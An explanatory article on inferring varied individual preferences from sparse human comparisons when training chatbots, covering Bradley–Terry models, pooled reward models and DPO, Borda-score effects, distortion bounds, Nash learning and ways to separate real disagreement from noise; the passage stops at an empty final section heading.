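# Learning diverse human values from sparse feedback

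## The problem and the basic models of human judgement

Developers use human judgements to help train and compare AI systems such as chatbots. People choose between outputs, rate them, or mark whether they fit a description, and most give only a few judgements. Learning diverse human values from sparse feedback is the problem of working out from these few judgements what each person prefers, or how each person applies an idea such as respect, when people differ in lasting ways. The field draws on the statistics of paired comparisons, the psychology of choice, the techniques behind film and shopping recommendations, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one decision.

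Suppose two users of a chatbot, Amir and Beth, both ask how a fixed-rate mortgage works, and each sees the same two answers. Answer A is four plain sentences. Answer B is a page long and includes a table of repayments. Amir picks A and Beth picks B. That week each votes on two more pairs of answers, about a recipe and a cover letter, and never votes again. The developer wants to know what kind of answer to give each of them next time. Perhaps Amir likes brevity in general. Perhaps he already knew most of it, or was reading on a phone, and would have picked B on another day. His votes on the recipe and the cover letter do little to show which explanation is right.

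Most people who vote on chatbots cast only a few votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, or 2.7 per person. The average stayed low as the site grew. The log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* runs to August 2024 and holds 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, about 3.7 each. (The identifiers derive from network addresses, so one may cover a whole office.) *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million votes. Both averages overstate how much the typical voter contributes, because the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that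 Chen and colleagues studied most closely. More than a third of all votes in their log also picked no winner, because they were ties or "both are bad".

More votes from strangers improve the estimate of the average voter's preferences but reveal almost nothing more about Amir's. Three choices between two options have only eight possible outcomes, so they can sort people into at most eight groups, while a personal ranking of the 50 models on Arena in January 2024 would need 49 separate score differences. The votes are also on different questions. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) treat each combination of a user and a task as a separate context, because the same person may want concise answers for some tasks and detailed ones for others.

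Data collectors can gather many judgements per person or per item, but either choice leaves gaps. Chiang and colleagues list a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations from only 143 people, about 2,400 each. We can learn a good deal about those 143 people from it, but little about how much everyone else varies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) instead had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, which shows how opinion divides on a pair but not much about any one of the 25.

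### Preferences, values and concepts

A preference ranks options for one person, as when Beth prefers a long answer to a short one. A value is a more general standard that underlies many preferences, such as honesty or thrift. A concept is a category into which a person sorts cases, such as hateful messages. Most people accept that preferences vary, but they can easily assume that each case has a right label under a concept and that anyone who labels it differently is mistaken.

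Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied what people mean by "respectful". They showed 21 people at the University of Waterloo a small grid world in which four software agents each own an orchard and a blue one gathers apples. All the participants labelled the same 50 scenes, judging whether the blue agent behaved respectfully. Their labels had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers found 12 different criteria in the participants' explanations. One person considered only whether the blue agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven criteria each. Only two participants used the same set of criteria.

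Careless labelling could also produce a low kappa, so the researchers also tested whether neural networks could predict the labels. A small network trained on 30 of one person's labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful scenes) of 59% for that person. A network trained on everyone's labels together had 21 times the data but reached only 48%, which is no better than guessing. People disagree less about some concepts. When nine other participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, kappa was 0.460, and networks trained on the pooled answers did about as well as those trained on one person's answers, or better.

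People who share an identity can disagree just as much about what is "hateful". In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge social media posts containing a slur against their own community that some members have reclaimed as a term of solidarity. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. Fewer than ten people judged each slur, so the figures are rough. But the researchers recruited all of them through networks for people working in AI, and such a narrow sample ought, if anything, to agree more than the wider community. Group membership still matters on average. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members of the group did, and content about Black people,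 LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Knowing a person's group therefore helps predict what they will call "hateful", but the prediction can easily be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score, s, and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

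P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d, often written σ(d). When the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, people sometimes pick the option they like less, and they do so more often when the two scores are close.

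The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so comparisons can show that Amir likes A better than B but not whether he thinks either is any good. Chiang and colleagues deal with this by fixing one model's score at zero and measuring the others relative to it. The differences also add up. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C and should win 88% of the time, even if nobody compared A with C. This helps a lot when data are sparse, but it is a strong assumption, because a person who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not fit the model.

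Fitting the scores means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Aiyer and Shao show that, for a single person and a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to A's losses, up to a fixed scale. Three wins in four comparisons give a gap of 1.1. One win in one comparison gives an infinite gap, because increasing any finite gap would make that vote more probable. Taken alone, Amir's one vote on the mortgage answers would imply that he could never choose the longer one. Any usable estimate of his preferences therefore needs something beyond his own votes, such as a limit on how large gaps can be or information about other people.

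### From judgements to a trained system

A leaderboard needs one score for each of a few dozen models, but training a chatbot requires scores for any answer to any question, including answers that no person has seen. Developers get these scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people will prefer an output. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, R(q, y), for a question q and an answer y. Each training example is a question with two answers, one that a person chose and one that they rejected. The reward model scores both answers, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap into a probability that a person would make the recorded choice, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the penalty −ln σ(R(q, chosen) − R(q, rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer already leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1, which produces a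 larger correction. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out this standard form, before adding a user's stored memories as a further input, and the standard form does not include the judge's identity. If Amir's true gap between the mortgage answers is 1 and Beth's is −1, a pooled reward model, fitted to both as if they were one person, gives a gap of zero, which is wrong for both.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of human judges. The chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because no person needs to read these new answers, a few hundred thousand human judgements can steer a system that produces far more text. The chatbot may drift towards odd texts that the reward model overrates,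 so developers often add what *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes as a constraint to a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. Training then maximises the average reward R(q, y) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The larger λ is, the more reward the chatbot must gain to justify moving away from the reference.

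Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the chatbot that best solves the RLHF problem gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(R/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. It follows that an answer's reward equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question. This term cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. DPO can therefore use the log-ratios, multiplied by λ, in place of rewards in the penalty above and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This removes a stage of training, but DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry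 assumption and, in its usual form, also ignores who made each choice.

### Origins

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. He assumed that the impression something makes on a person, such as how serious a crime seems, varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two things reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. Thurstone first stated the law for one observer who judges many times, then extended it to groups whose members each judge a pair once, replacing the variation within one person with the variation between people. Meanwhile, Ernst Zermelo developed a closely related method for ranking players in tournaments. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the version named after them, which uses the logistic curve where Thurstone used the normal one.

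Research on recommendation started from the assumption that people's preferences differ. Collaborative filtering, which took shape in the early 1990s, predicts how someone will rate an item from the ratings of people whose past ratings resemble theirs. It uses these predictions to fill in a table of users and items that is almost entirely blank.

Researchers have used comparisons to train modern AI systems since 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* traces the approach from there to Long Ouyang and colleagues, who applied it in 2022 to language models that follow instructions. Like Thurstone's model, this work used a single scale for a whole group. Later work returned to borrowing information between similar users, using reward models that combine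 shared factors with a few coefficients for each user.

### Noise, lasting differences and change

When Amir picks A and Beth picks B, the disagreement may be noise, the part of an answer that would come out differently if the same person faced the same question again with the same preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer "much" better, and in 59% where they had said "slightly". If there were no ties, a person who picked one side of each pair with 80% probability would agree with themselves 68% of the time. The sample is small, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on disagreement among annotators, cites a similar result from Gavin Abercrombie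 and colleagues, whose annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Fatigue, the order of the options and a wish to finish quickly all contribute. Forcing a choice also contributes, because a person with no preference must still give an answer, and it looks like any other. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates this case from ordinary noise.

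Asking the same people again averages out noise but leaves heterogeneity. If Beth would pick the long answer on most days and Amir the short one, repeated questions will make their disagreement clearer. A single tally cannot distinguish heterogeneity from noise. When A wins 73% of votes, every voter may lean towards A with a gap of 1, or 73% of voters may always want A and the other 27% always want B. Giving everyone A would serve the first population well, but in the second it would give more than a quarter of people the wrong answer every time.

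The third possibility is drift, a change in the person between one judgement and the next. Chen and colleagues looked for it in 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points among voter identifiers that they could follow for at least a month, so newcomers with higher standards cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. People had become stricter about what counted as an acceptable answer without, on average, changing which answer they preferred. The average could still hide individuals who moved in opposite directions, and three or four votes per person are too few to show much about that. People can also change much faster, as several of Blair and colleagues' participants did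 when they widened their definition of respect within a single session, after they saw scenes that did not fit their first definition or read alternatives that the system had suggested.

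## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A pooled reward model gives the two mortgage answers equal scores because Amir's and Beth's preferences cancel out. Those scores correctly represent their average preference, though neither of them rates the answers equally. When people also differ in how strongly they prefer something, the pooled model can get the average wrong too, and collecting more votes of the same kind does not correct that error.

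### Averaging votes and averaging preferences

Suppose each option has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and everyone chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. If L is a person's utility for A minus their utility for B, they pick A with probability σ(βL), where σ is the logistic function and β is the temperature (in this usage, a higher temperature makes choices less random). A developer who collects one vote each from many strangers learns the average of these probabilities, E[σ(βL)], but which option has the higher average utility depends on E[L]. Aiyer and Shao point out that, because the logistic function is curved, the average probability can be above one half while the average of L is below zero.

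Let β be 5, and let 60% of users prefer A by 0.5 while 40% prefer B by 0.9. A's supporters vote for it with probability σ(2.5), or 92.4%, and B's supporters vote for A with probability σ(−4.5), or 1.1%. A therefore gets 0.6 × 92.4% + 0.4 × 1.1%, or about 56%, of the votes. The average gap is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.06, so B has the higher average utility. A pooled reward model fitted to these votes would still score A 0.05 higher than B.

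The error arises because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 0.9 is almost twice a gap of 0.5, but it raises the chance of voting for the favourite only from 92.4% to 98.9%. No vote counts for more than one, so a mild preference in the larger group outweighs a strong one in the smaller group. If people's gaps were spread symmetrically around their average, the option with the higher average utility would always win the vote. Aiyer and Shao cite work by Ali Aouad and colleagues, who recover average utility by assuming a similar symmetry.

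Calling A the wrong winner also assumes that we can compare one person's 0.5 with another person's 0.9. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strong a person's preference is from how consistently they choose, but someone may choose consistently because they are decisive, not because they care strongly. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to object to A winning.

With three or more options, the pooled votes may not match any single set of scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group scores three options 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. At a temperature of 1, the pooled votes imply a gap of 1 between the first two options and 1.42 between the last two. Those gaps add up to 2.42, but votes between the first and third options imply a gap of 2.40.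 The mismatch is small here, but it remains however many people vote.

### Why pooled training follows the Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree ranks options by their Borda scores, the share of comparisons each option wins. This result assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

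The proof follows from where training stops. Training raises an option's score while the option wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it while the option wins less often. It stops when every option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, apart from a small correction for any penalty on large scores. The predicted share for an option with score t is the average of σ(t − s) over the scores s of all the options. This average always rises with t, so an option with a larger share of wins must have a higher score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the same order, in that the answer with the highest Borda score gains the most probability relative to the reference model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat this as a case of developers adopting a voting rule unintentionally.

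Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is, which instructions they followed and what mood they were in. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families. When asked, most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a minor inconvenience but deprives the minority of information they may need to afford college.

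If people always choose the option they like better, an option's Borda score is its average percentile across people's rankings. A low-income student may rank information about the grant first, but the score doesn't reflect how strongly the student prefers it to everything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also protect people, since giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against a strong rival to their favourite even when they like that rival.

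Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option's utility. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because income changes the value of Pell Grant content far more than the value of most other content. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average-utility ranking from anonymous comparisons, so replacing the Borda score with another formula would not solve the problem.

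### Summary lengths and the choice of alternatives

Shirali and colleagues show the effect with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users, who choose with a temperature of 1:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons with the other lengths, while short and long ones each win 49.8%. A pooled reward model therefore ranks medium first, although no group strongly favours it. The lead is only 0.013 on the reward scale, so its effect depends on how hard the developer optimises. If the reference chatbot writes each length equally often and the penalty for moving away from it, λ, is 1, the trained chatbot still writes all three about equally often. As λ falls towards zero,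 it writes only medium summaries. That outcome is defensible, because two of the three groups prefer medium to short and two prefer medium to long. It is a mistake only if a gain of 3 for one group should outweigh gains of 1 for two others.

The Borda score also depends on which alternatives people saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer also has the highest Borda score. If the third answer makes up 4%, the first overtakes the second, because the first does better in comparisons with the third. This reversal occurs even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

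To find out how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, and inferred each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that gave it. They then computed Borda scores with all the answers sampled equally often, and found the smallest change in sampling that would alter the ranking. Changing the sampling could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to alter the ranking.

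For one of the questions, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it ranked second or third in every group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

The survey test is indirect because respondents did not compare pairs of answers, and an answer about a person's own plans is not a preference between two chatbot outputs. The test also treats each party as a single type, so it counts all disagreement within a party as noise and may hide some of the heterogeneity. Even so, no change in sampling could alter the ranking for four in five questions, and Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions. They suggest that the groups often answered in similar ways.

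### When one Bradley–Terry model fits everyone

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for pooled comparisons to fit one Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt must have a single positive number h(y), such that the odds of people preferring y to z are h(y)/h(z) for every pair that people compared. The reward is then the logarithm of h.

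A Bradley–Terry model fits, and so the condition holds, exactly when the preferences could have come from drawing the chosen answer to a prompt from one distribution and, independently, the rejected answer from another. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being drawn as the chosen answer and its probability of being drawn as the rejected one. Developers can satisfy the condition by generating good and bad answers separately. They are likely to violate it if they create each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then related.

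When the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the pooled choice probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears, so sampling can affect the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on simulated comparisons among 16 items, using one set of preferences that fitted a Bradley–Terry model and an altered set that did not. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining gap came mainly from the model's inability to represent the altered preferences.

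If a Bradley–Terry model does fit, it no longer matters which options are compared once there are enough data, provided that the comparisons connect all the options. But a good fit does not show that the reward model has learned average utility. The pooled votes on summary lengths fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, yet the model puts medium 0.013 above the other two lengths even though medium has the lowest average reward. Any set of votes between only two options also fits, including the 56% majority for A. A developer who checks only how well the reward model predicts pooled votes would miss both errors.

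### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each output a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for a normal distribution, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

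where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility values. A wide distribution marks an output on which something missing from the data may be affecting people's judgements.

The researchers summarise a dataset with r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between outputs rather than from the spread within each output's distribution. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The normal-distribution version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined without labels. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the data lowered r² in both versions,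 but the first version gave 0.53 on the combined data and the second gave 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, so no fixed value of r² shows that a dataset is mixed.

They also used the distributions to make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 20.3% with the version that uses normal distributions and 13.4% with the other, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Scoring by the mean instead raised the rate to 30.5% and 32.1%, respectively. These figures date from 2023 and concern reward models, not finished chatbots.

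A wide distribution shows that judgements vary but does not explain why. Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's own inconsistency as hidden context, so the spread may come from noise as well as from differences between people, and separating the two requires other kinds of labels. The model also treats the utilities of the two outputs as independent draws, so it cannot represent that the people who like one output are the same people who dislike the other.

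### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a training method's distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any permitted chatbot could achieve by the average utility of the chatbot the method produces with unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that in the worst case people get, on average, half the utility they could have had. In the example with A and B, if everyone's less favoured option is worth nothing to them, A gives an average utility of 0.30 and B gives 0.36, a ratio of 1.2.

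If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. For example, 4.8% of users might value one special option at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and all others at 0.02. The minority's strong preferences balance the majority's weak ones, so every pair of options splits the vote 50–50. With one vote per person, the data look like coin flips, so a method can only guess which option is special, and with hundreds of options it will almost always guess wrong. The special option has an average utility of 0.048, about 2.5 times the others' 0.019.

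Several votes from the same person could in principle identify the special option, because its supporters would choose it repeatedly. RLHF does not use that information and remains subject to the bound. Aiyer and Shao show that repeated comparisons of the same pair by the same person can recover the average-utility ranking.

Gölz and colleagues also studied Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF. It replaces reward scores with a game between two chatbots, in which each one's payoff is the margin by which people prefer its answers to the other's. The goal of training is an equilibrium strategy, which may mix several answers and wins at least half the votes, on average, against any permitted rival. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from the reference model, the method is equivalent to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

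The guarantee for Nash learning follows from Gölz and colleagues' bounds. At β = 5, these bounds imply that chatbot x's share of the votes against chatbot y is at most 0.5 + 1.25 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y), where U is average utility. If x is the Nash chatbot and y is the best permitted chatbot, x wins at least half the votes, so 1.25 × U(x) must be at least 0.49 × U(y). The best chatbot's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.5, times the Nash chatbot's. This matches the lower bound for methods that use one comparison per user, so none of them can offer a better worst-case guarantee.

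The results for large β are:

| Method | No limit on moving from the reference | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two are equivalent in this setting.

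RLHF can do much worse under a limit because it may learn a poor ranking of the answers the chatbot is able to give. Suppose β is 5 and people see answer C 150 times as often as A or B. A 3% minority values B at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. A and B are mostly compared with C, and because of the minority, B wins 3.6% of those comparisons while A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the reference chatbot almost never writes C and the limit stops it from learning to, RLHF moves it towards B, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead of A, which has 0.19. Nash learning compares A and B directly and would choose A, which wins 71% of those votes. RLHF's distortion has no upper bound when some pairs are sampled much more often than others. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind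 of model and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning limits how bad the result can be, but it does not correct every error of pooling. In the example with β = 5 and two options, it would still choose A, which wins 56% of the votes. It would also still choose medium summaries, which beat both other lengths.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A method with high distortion can perform badly in the worst case but may still perform well for most populations. The proofs use deliberately unusual populations, and the bounds depend on β, which varies with how consistent people are. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which someone would choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. At that value, Nash learning has a distortion of about 2.34. The exponential bound for RLHF also requires a large mismatch between the answers that people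 compare and those that the reference chatbot writes. Developers often have people compare the chatbot's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when there is no such mismatch. The ratios assume unlimited comparisons, though Gölz and colleagues also bound the further loss from a finite number for Borda voting and Nash learning. They analyse each prompt separately, so they leave out errors from applying judgements on one prompt to another.

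Shirali and colleagues ran a less extreme test. They relabelled HH-RLHF with the choices of three equally common types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations, and used the labels to train Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward of the three types. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. DPO scored 67.4% with pooled labels and 71.7% with agreed ones, so most of its errors remained even without disagreement. Pooling lowered both scores by about four percentage points, but the scores do not measure how much utility would be lost on the wrongly ordered pairs.

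## Which kinds of feedback can separate real disagreement from noise

Suppose thousands of people each see the two mortgage answers once, have to pick one, and divide 50–50. Three different populations could produce that split, and the developer should respond differently to each. Everyone may waver, preferring A on one day and B on the next, in which case either answer will do. Half may always want A while the other half always want B, in which case Amir and Beth should get different answers. Or nobody may prefer either answer, and people pick at random because the form doesn't let them abstain. In that case, the developer should ask a more specific question before acting on the votes.

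More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the three populations, because all three would keep splitting 50–50. Saravanan and colleagues work out what each kind of feedback makes identifiable, meaning what a developer could determine with unlimited amounts of it. They describe the answers to a question with three numbers. The first is the average lean, μ. A person's lean is the probability that they prefer A minus the probability that they prefer B, so it runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). The second is persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance of the lean across people. The third is hidden abstention, α, which is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it.

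Anonymous forced choices identify only μ. If people who would rather abstain toss a fair coin, A's share of the votes is (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. A lopsided vote also leaves a lot open. With a 70–30 split, μ is 0.4, hidden abstention could be anything from 0 to 60%, and persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.84. Two further kinds of feedback narrow this down:

| | Forced choice | Same person asked twice | "Neither" allowed |
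|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50–50 | Answers differ 50% of the time | 50–50, nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 50–50 | Answers never differ | 50–50, nobody abstains |
| Everyone would rather abstain | 50–50 | Answers differ 50% of the time | Everyone abstains |

To tell all three populations apart, a developer needs both repeated questions, which identify the two groups with firm preferences, and an abstain option, which identifies the people with no preference.

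### Asking the same person twice

Persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A person with lean m gives different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2, and two people drawn at random disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Averaging the first expression over everyone and subtracting it from the second leaves τ/2. If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer 15% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.50 − 0.15), or 0.70. The highest possible value is 1, which occurs when people are split evenly and each person always gives the same answer.

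A τ of 0.70 is still consistent with more than one population. Half the people could favour each answer, with everyone picking their favourite 92% of the time. Or 35% could always want A, 35% could always want B, and the remaining 30% could have no preference. In both populations, people disagree with themselves 15% of the time on average, and Saravanan and colleagues show that 30% is the most hidden abstention consistent with these figures. An abstain option would distinguish the two populations, because nobody would use it in the first and 30% would in the second. On its own, though, the option identifies only μ and α. If the votes split evenly and nobody abstained, τ could still be anything from 0 to 1.

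Measuring these quantities for even one question takes many answers. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who chooses between averaging the votes, personalising and asking again, depending on whether τ and α exceed 0.15. The true values were at least 0.13 away from that threshold. Their general guarantee, which is cautious, implies that about 36,000 forced choices, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with an abstain option are enough to make the right choice on one such question with 95% confidence. In the simulation, the developer had 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 answers of each of the other two kinds, and could reliably tell the three cases apart only by using all of them. All the data came from the model itself, so the test confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence about how people answer.

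Estimating the average τ over many questions takes far fewer answers per question, because the identity also holds for averages. Three answers per question are enough, two from one person and one from somebody else. Across a few thousand questions, the gap between the two rates of disagreement gives the average τ, but it can't show which questions divide people. This suits sparse feedback and fits Saravanan and colleagues' suggestion that developers collect repeats for a small calibration set and single votes for the rest.

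### What an "abstain" button leaves open

It is optimistic to assume that people with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no preference, and three-quarters of them pick whichever answer is listed first. If everyone else divides evenly, the first answer still gets 60% of the votes. When the developer doesn't know how people break ties, forced choices can't even show which way people lean on average. Randomising the order corrects for a habit of picking the first answer, but not for a habit of picking the longer one. Repeating the question would make the habit of picking longer answers look like a firm preference, because someone who always breaks ties that way gives the same answer every time.

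A single "neither" button also combines different reasons for not choosing. Two answers may be equally good, or one may be clearer and the other more complete, with no obvious way to weigh one quality against the other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that one button identifies only the combined share of ties and incomparable answers, while separate buttons identify each share. Offering the abstain option to the same person twice also shows whether some people habitually abstain, and whether those people lean towards A or B when they do choose.

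A high τ also does not show that people hold different values. Beth may consistently prefer the longer answer because she thought the instructions asked for the most complete one. This difference would persist over any number of repeats, but clearer instructions might remove it.

### Two labels from one person

Shirali and colleagues instead aim to train one chatbot that gives people the highest average reward. They ask how much a developer must know about who supplied each label, and consider three levels of information: anonymous labels, pairs of labels linked to the same person, and labels from every type of user on every item.

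The impossibility result from the previous section applies to anonymous labels, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous relation between reward gaps and choice probabilities. They also show that the usual training methods, which minimise a penalty summed over the data, cannot reliably estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, and this rules out even a rough correction.

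Linking two labels to one person makes a correction possible. Ordinary DPO treats the share of people who choose A as σ(d), where d is the average reward gap. The corrected version uses

σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) × V,

where V is the variance of the gap between people and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures its curvature. Suppose half of users prefer A by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and a single person with that gap would choose A 73% of the time. The two groups choose A 88% and 50% of the time, which averages 69%. Ordinary DPO would take 69% to mean a gap of 0.80. With V set to its true value of 1, the correction gives a gap of 1.03.

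To estimate V, Shirali and colleagues train a separate model on the linked labels to predict how likely one person is to make both of two choices. They then apply it to two copies of the same question. In the example, one person picks A both times with probability 51.3%, while two different people both pick A with probability 47.7%. The difference, 0.036, is a quarter of τ. Dividing this difference by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average gap gives 0.94, close to the true V. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the two linked labels can be about different questions. However, the model must then extrapolate from those labels to how a person would answer an exact repeat, and any error in that extrapolation carries over to the estimate of V.

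The paper tests the correction only in a small artificial setting, not on a language model. The setting has 40 possible prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the best policy favoured responses nearer to the two outer types. The corrected version moved towards the best policy, and moved further with a stronger correction than the theory recommends. The approximation gets worse as people differ more. In the earlier example, where 60% of users had a gap of 2.5 and 40% had a gap of −4.5, the formula predicts that A gets 64% of the votes, but the true share is 56%. Without the correction, the prediction would be 43%, which gives the wrong winner.

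### Labels from every type of user

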